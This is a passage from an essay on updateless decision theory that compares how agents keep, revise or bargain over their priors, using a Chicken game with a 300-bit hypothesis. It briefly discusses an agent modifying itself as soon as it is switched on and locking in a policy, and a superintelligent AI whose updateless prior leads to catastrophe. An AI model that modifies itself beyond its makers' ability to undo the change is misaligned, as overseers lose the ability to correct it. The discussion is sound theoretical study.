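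A's policy looks foolish in the game where it crashes, but the crash doesn't show that A's prior was wrong, because the prior was meant to cover all the games A might have faced. If a fraction q of opponents are crazy, always daring earns −10q on average, and giving way earns −1. With one crazy opponent in a thousand, A averages −0.01, far better than B. With one in five, A averages −2, which is worse than B.

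### Keeping the prior

The simplest position is that A should keep its weight because the prior is its own best judgment. *In defense of open-minded UDT* gives this view to an imaginary critic, who cites a result by Ben Levinstein. When an agent works out which beliefs would be most useful for its later decisions, its own beliefs tend to come out best. Demski replies that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers without knowing what they are. If she trusts them completely, then

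P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = y) = y

so on learning that Bob gives X a probability of y, she adopts y herself. "Bob" can also be Alice's own later self.

This formula limits how small a weight A can consistently hold. A's present probability for the crazy type must equal the average of the probabilities it might reach after reflection, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. If A sees even a one-in-a-million chance that careful reflection on priors would lead it to give the crazy type a probability of 1/10, its present probability must be at least one in ten million. To hold 2^-300, A has to be almost perfectly certain that such reflection would leave the weight negligible. An agent with any doubt about whether counting a program's bits is the right method can't justify that much certainty by counting them.

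Admitting the doubt isn't enough to make A swerve. One in ten million is far below the threshold of 1/10, so A keeps daring if it judges its policy by how it does on average. To swerve, it has to reflect and then act on the result. The imaginary critic says A can treat that result as one more observation, with no special procedure for changing priors. Demski objects that the first prior would then have to contain every prior the agent might arrive at, and the later ones may be at least as large.

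Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues more broadly against standing by an early prior. Wyeth accepts that reasonable priors will usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent gives up this protection, so updatelessness magnifies any errors in its prior. An updating agent can correct an error of 300 bits with about 300 one-bit observations, but no later observation corrects it for an updateless agent in a linked decision.

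Wyeth is even more worried about agents that are updateless about mathematics, since being wrong once about a calculation may leave them following a stupid strategy forever. The damage also depends on how early a prior the agent uses. Some versions of updatelessness use one from before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about its universe.

Wyeth proposes instead an agent that chooses its future policies using everything it knows at the time. If it commits after seeing 300 replies that fit the code of fairness, it gives the code even odds with the ordinary type. But such an agent may start to modify itself as soon as someone switches it on, when its weight for the code is still 2^-300, and it may then lock in the same policy as A. Wyeth acknowledges the problem and suggests that makers not let a new agent modify itself unless they can undo the change and restart it.

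### Revising the prior on reflection

Philosophers sometimes express open-mindedness as a rule that no coherent hypothesis may have a probability of zero. A follows this rule for all computable hypotheses but still crashes. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) objects that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could follow the rule.

Another kind of open-mindedness would let A reconsider weights it already has. According to Clifton, open-minded updatelessness originally let an agent revise its prior in two ways, by becoming aware of new possibilities and by "philosophy", meaning reflection on the principles for setting priors. The informal definition in *Open-minded updatelessness* covers only the first, and Macé and colleagues leave the second for future work. A short definition that Demski last edited in May 2026 is looser, and allows "some changes in probabilities,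 without fully updating on evidence". In the comments on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, Wei Dai also treats what our priors should be as a philosophical question, and doubts that it has much to do with learning.

Demski supports revision with a thought experiment. The designers of a superintelligent AI know exactly what people value, but have narrowed the human prior only to two candidates, P1 and P2. The AI will be able to find out which is right. If P1 is right, an AI that acts updatelessly on an equal mixture of the two will cause a catastrophe. The designers would want the AI to learn which candidate is right and then use only that one. Demski argues that we are in a similar position toward our own priors, since we are still finding out which one we endorse.

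One commenter saw no need to revise the weight in such cases. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless agent runs the computation and opens the one with $100, or leaves both closed if it has no time. Demski agrees that this works when each hypothesis concerns only its own world. It fails when a hypothesis also gives importance to what happens in other worlds, as in the linked version of his example about puppies and rainbows, where the agent made rainbows after learning that only puppies had value.

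If A may reflect, it can revise the 2^-300 weight it gives the crazy type. A might conclude that its reference machine was a bad choice and adopt one with a short command for that type. But even a large revision may not change A's decision. If the new machine puts the odds at 1 to 16, the crazy type has a probability of 1/17 (about 6 percent), so A still dares.

The timing of the reflection also matters. If A starts to doubt its principles only because it sees a crash coming, a normal predictor can trigger that doubt by daring, and A is then in effect updating on the dare. A revision avoids this if A would have reached the same conclusion after seeing the opponent swerve. In practice, A may be unable to tell whether it would have. The critic who raised commitment races doubted that anyone can cleanly discard evidence about the world while keeping insights about priors.

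### Learning after a delay

Demski also considers agents that stay updateless for a while but eventually accept what they observe. Let P0 be the agent's prior and Pn be P0 updated on the first n observations. Demski states two conditions.

Learning-UDT (UDT is short for updateless decision theory) requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pn, the nth updated version of its prior. This includes P0, the original prior, so the same acts must eventually be optimal under it and under each updated version.

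Eventual Learning requires the agent to use the prior P_f(t) at time t, where f(t) grows without limit but may lag far behind t. Such an agent doesn't have to keep following P0.

The repeated mugging on a single coin toss shows the effect of the second condition. The agent pays each week until f(t) includes the toss, then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, a slow enough agent can keep paying, because the prior it uses each week does not yet include the latest toss.

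A's prior violates the first condition if A plays Chicken repeatedly against the same driver. Once the driver has dared, A should swerve in all later rounds according to P1, but should still dare according to P0. Learning-UDT rules out A's combination of prior and decision problem but offers no way to repair it. Demski leaves open whether any prior can meet the condition and still be rich enough for learning about many kinds of problems.

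Eventual Learning lets a 300-bit hypothesis gain influence, at a speed that depends on f. Suppose the opponent gives one reply per round, each reply provides one bit of evidence for the code of fairness, and ordinary opponents can't imitate the code. The prior the agent uses reaches even odds when f(t) is 300. If f(t) is t/10, this happens in round 3,000. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, it happens in round 2^300, which no agent will reach. Both choices satisfy the condition, but neither helps an agent that plays only once.

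The delay preserves some of the deterrent effect of standing firm. Suppose f(t) is t/10 rounded down, and the other driver has the same payoffs as A. Against a crazy driver, A crashes nine times and begins to swerve in the tenth round. A normal driver who wants to pass for crazy must also crash nine times. Each crash leaves this driver 9 worse off than giving way would, and each later win leaves it 1 better off, so the bluff is worthwhile only if the game continues for more than 81 further rounds. If A took longer to begin swerving, it would deter more bluffers but also crash more often.

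The imaginary critic in Demski's essay raises a standard objection to any such scheme, that an agent that foresees it will update later has a reason to modify itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent wouldn't modify itself too, and he expects one with a broad prior to do so out of ignorance. He uses Eventual Learning to show that updatelessness can conflict with learning, which an agent needs to discover what decision problem it faces. He doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

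### Bargaining between hypotheses

How much a hypothesis influences an updateless agent normally depends on its weight. Demski has explored an alternative in which the agent treats its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and adopts the policy they would agree on. He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

In the 2024 essay, this is only a sketch. Omega comes five times, always with the same coin toss, to an agent that has $500. Each time the agent pays $100, it would have gained $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

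| Payments | Wealth in the branch that benefits | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice, whereas one that maximized expected money would pay all five times. Multiplying final wealth assumes that both branches would get nothing if the negotiation failed, which is odd for a branch that could refuse to pay.

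Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) replaces that assumption. If the hypotheses fail to agree, the agent follows the policy π0 that an updating agent would follow. The negotiated policy π maximizes the product, over all hypotheses h, of the gains

U(h, π) − U(h, π0)

where U(h, π) is the expected utility of π if h is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. It is meant to guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than under the updating policy.

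In Chicken, the updating policy is to swerve if the other driver dares, which gives −1 under both hypotheses. Always daring would gain 1 if the predictor is normal and lose 9 if it is crazy. The guarantee therefore rules out always daring, and A swerves. Any nonzero weight on the crazy type has this effect, whether it is 2^-300 or 1/2. A could dare only if its prior left out the crazy type entirely. The difference between a tiny weight and none matters more under this position than under any other discussed here.

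Demski describes the result as using a "fair" prior in place of the agent's "honest" one. In A's case, swerving maximizes expected utility only under a prior that assigns the crazy type a probability of at least 1/10. But normal predictors foresee the swerve and dare, so A gets −1 in every game where it could have had 0.

Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the outcome depend less on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. For a hypothesis with probability 2^-300, this factor is almost exactly 1 for any positive gain of ordinary size. Even a gain of 10^100 changes the product by only about one part in 10^88. The hypothesis keeps its guarantee but has almost no effect on how the agent divides any further gains.

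The guarantee also protects hypotheses that Demski would like the agent to ignore. In Lizard World, the agent is rewarded for acting as an updating agent would, so the fallback policy is already optimal there. A policy of paying counterfactual muggers on Earth makes the agent worse off if Lizard World is real. The guarantee therefore forbids that policy, however small Lizard World's weight, unless the agent can make up for the loss in Lizard World some other way. The 2024 essay had raised the hope that a fair bargain would give little to such "greedy" worlds.

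Demski points out a related weakness, which is that no policy can benefit two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities. The product is then zero for every policy that leaves those two as they were, so the rule can't choose among improvements for the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which is a serious concern with a prior as broad as a universal prior, no policy improves on the fallback for some hypotheses without harming others. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses. If the agent picks the coalition by weight, it may leave out a 300-bit hypothesis, which would then be effectively absent again.

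In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, cousin_it questioned the need for a bargain. If the agent gives even odds to two theories of what it values, and each theory cares equally about all worlds, it should simply make whatever takes the fewest resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds fully express what the agent wants. If they express uncertainty about its true values, he prefers a policy that the agent can know is better by those values, whichever they are. He believes the same applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. The guarantee makes sense for A if 2^-300 is a provisional figure that may be badly wrong. If A is sure of the figure, the guarantee only makes it lose to normal predictors.

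### No general rule for safe revisions

Martín Soto, commenting on Demski's 2024 essay, argues that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Learning which prior it endorses can harm an agent, just as learning what its opponent has done can, because the endorsement is also a fact about the world and another agent could punish the agent for acting on it. For any rule of revision, there is a possible environment in which agents that follow the rule do badly. If the rule is simple, a universal prior may give that environment a weight much larger than 2^-300.

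Demski is willing to assume that such punishment doesn't occur to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory behaves reasonably when the assumption fails. He also thinks that an agent facing many similar decisions can combine the advantages of both approaches, for example by paying a repeated mugger only some of the time. This compromise doesn't help a driver who plays Chicken only once. Soto accepts that an agent can respond to the information in some decisions and not in others, but says that in each one it must still do one or the other. He would rather study which updates tend to be safe for beings with our priors in our environment.

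Clifton answers Soto by distinguishing two cases. In the first, the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm it, such as an opponent who punishes open-mindedness. If that reason has enough weight, open-minded updatelessness can itself imply that the agent should stop revising. In the second, the agent knows of no such reason, and it would be arbitrary to assume that revision does more harm than good.

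A does know of a specific reason. Normal predictors will dare if they foresee that it will raise the weight of the crazy type above 1/10, and A will lose 1 in every game against them. Whether that loss is too large depends on how common normal predictors are compared with crazy ones, and A can't answer that without first deciding which prior to use.
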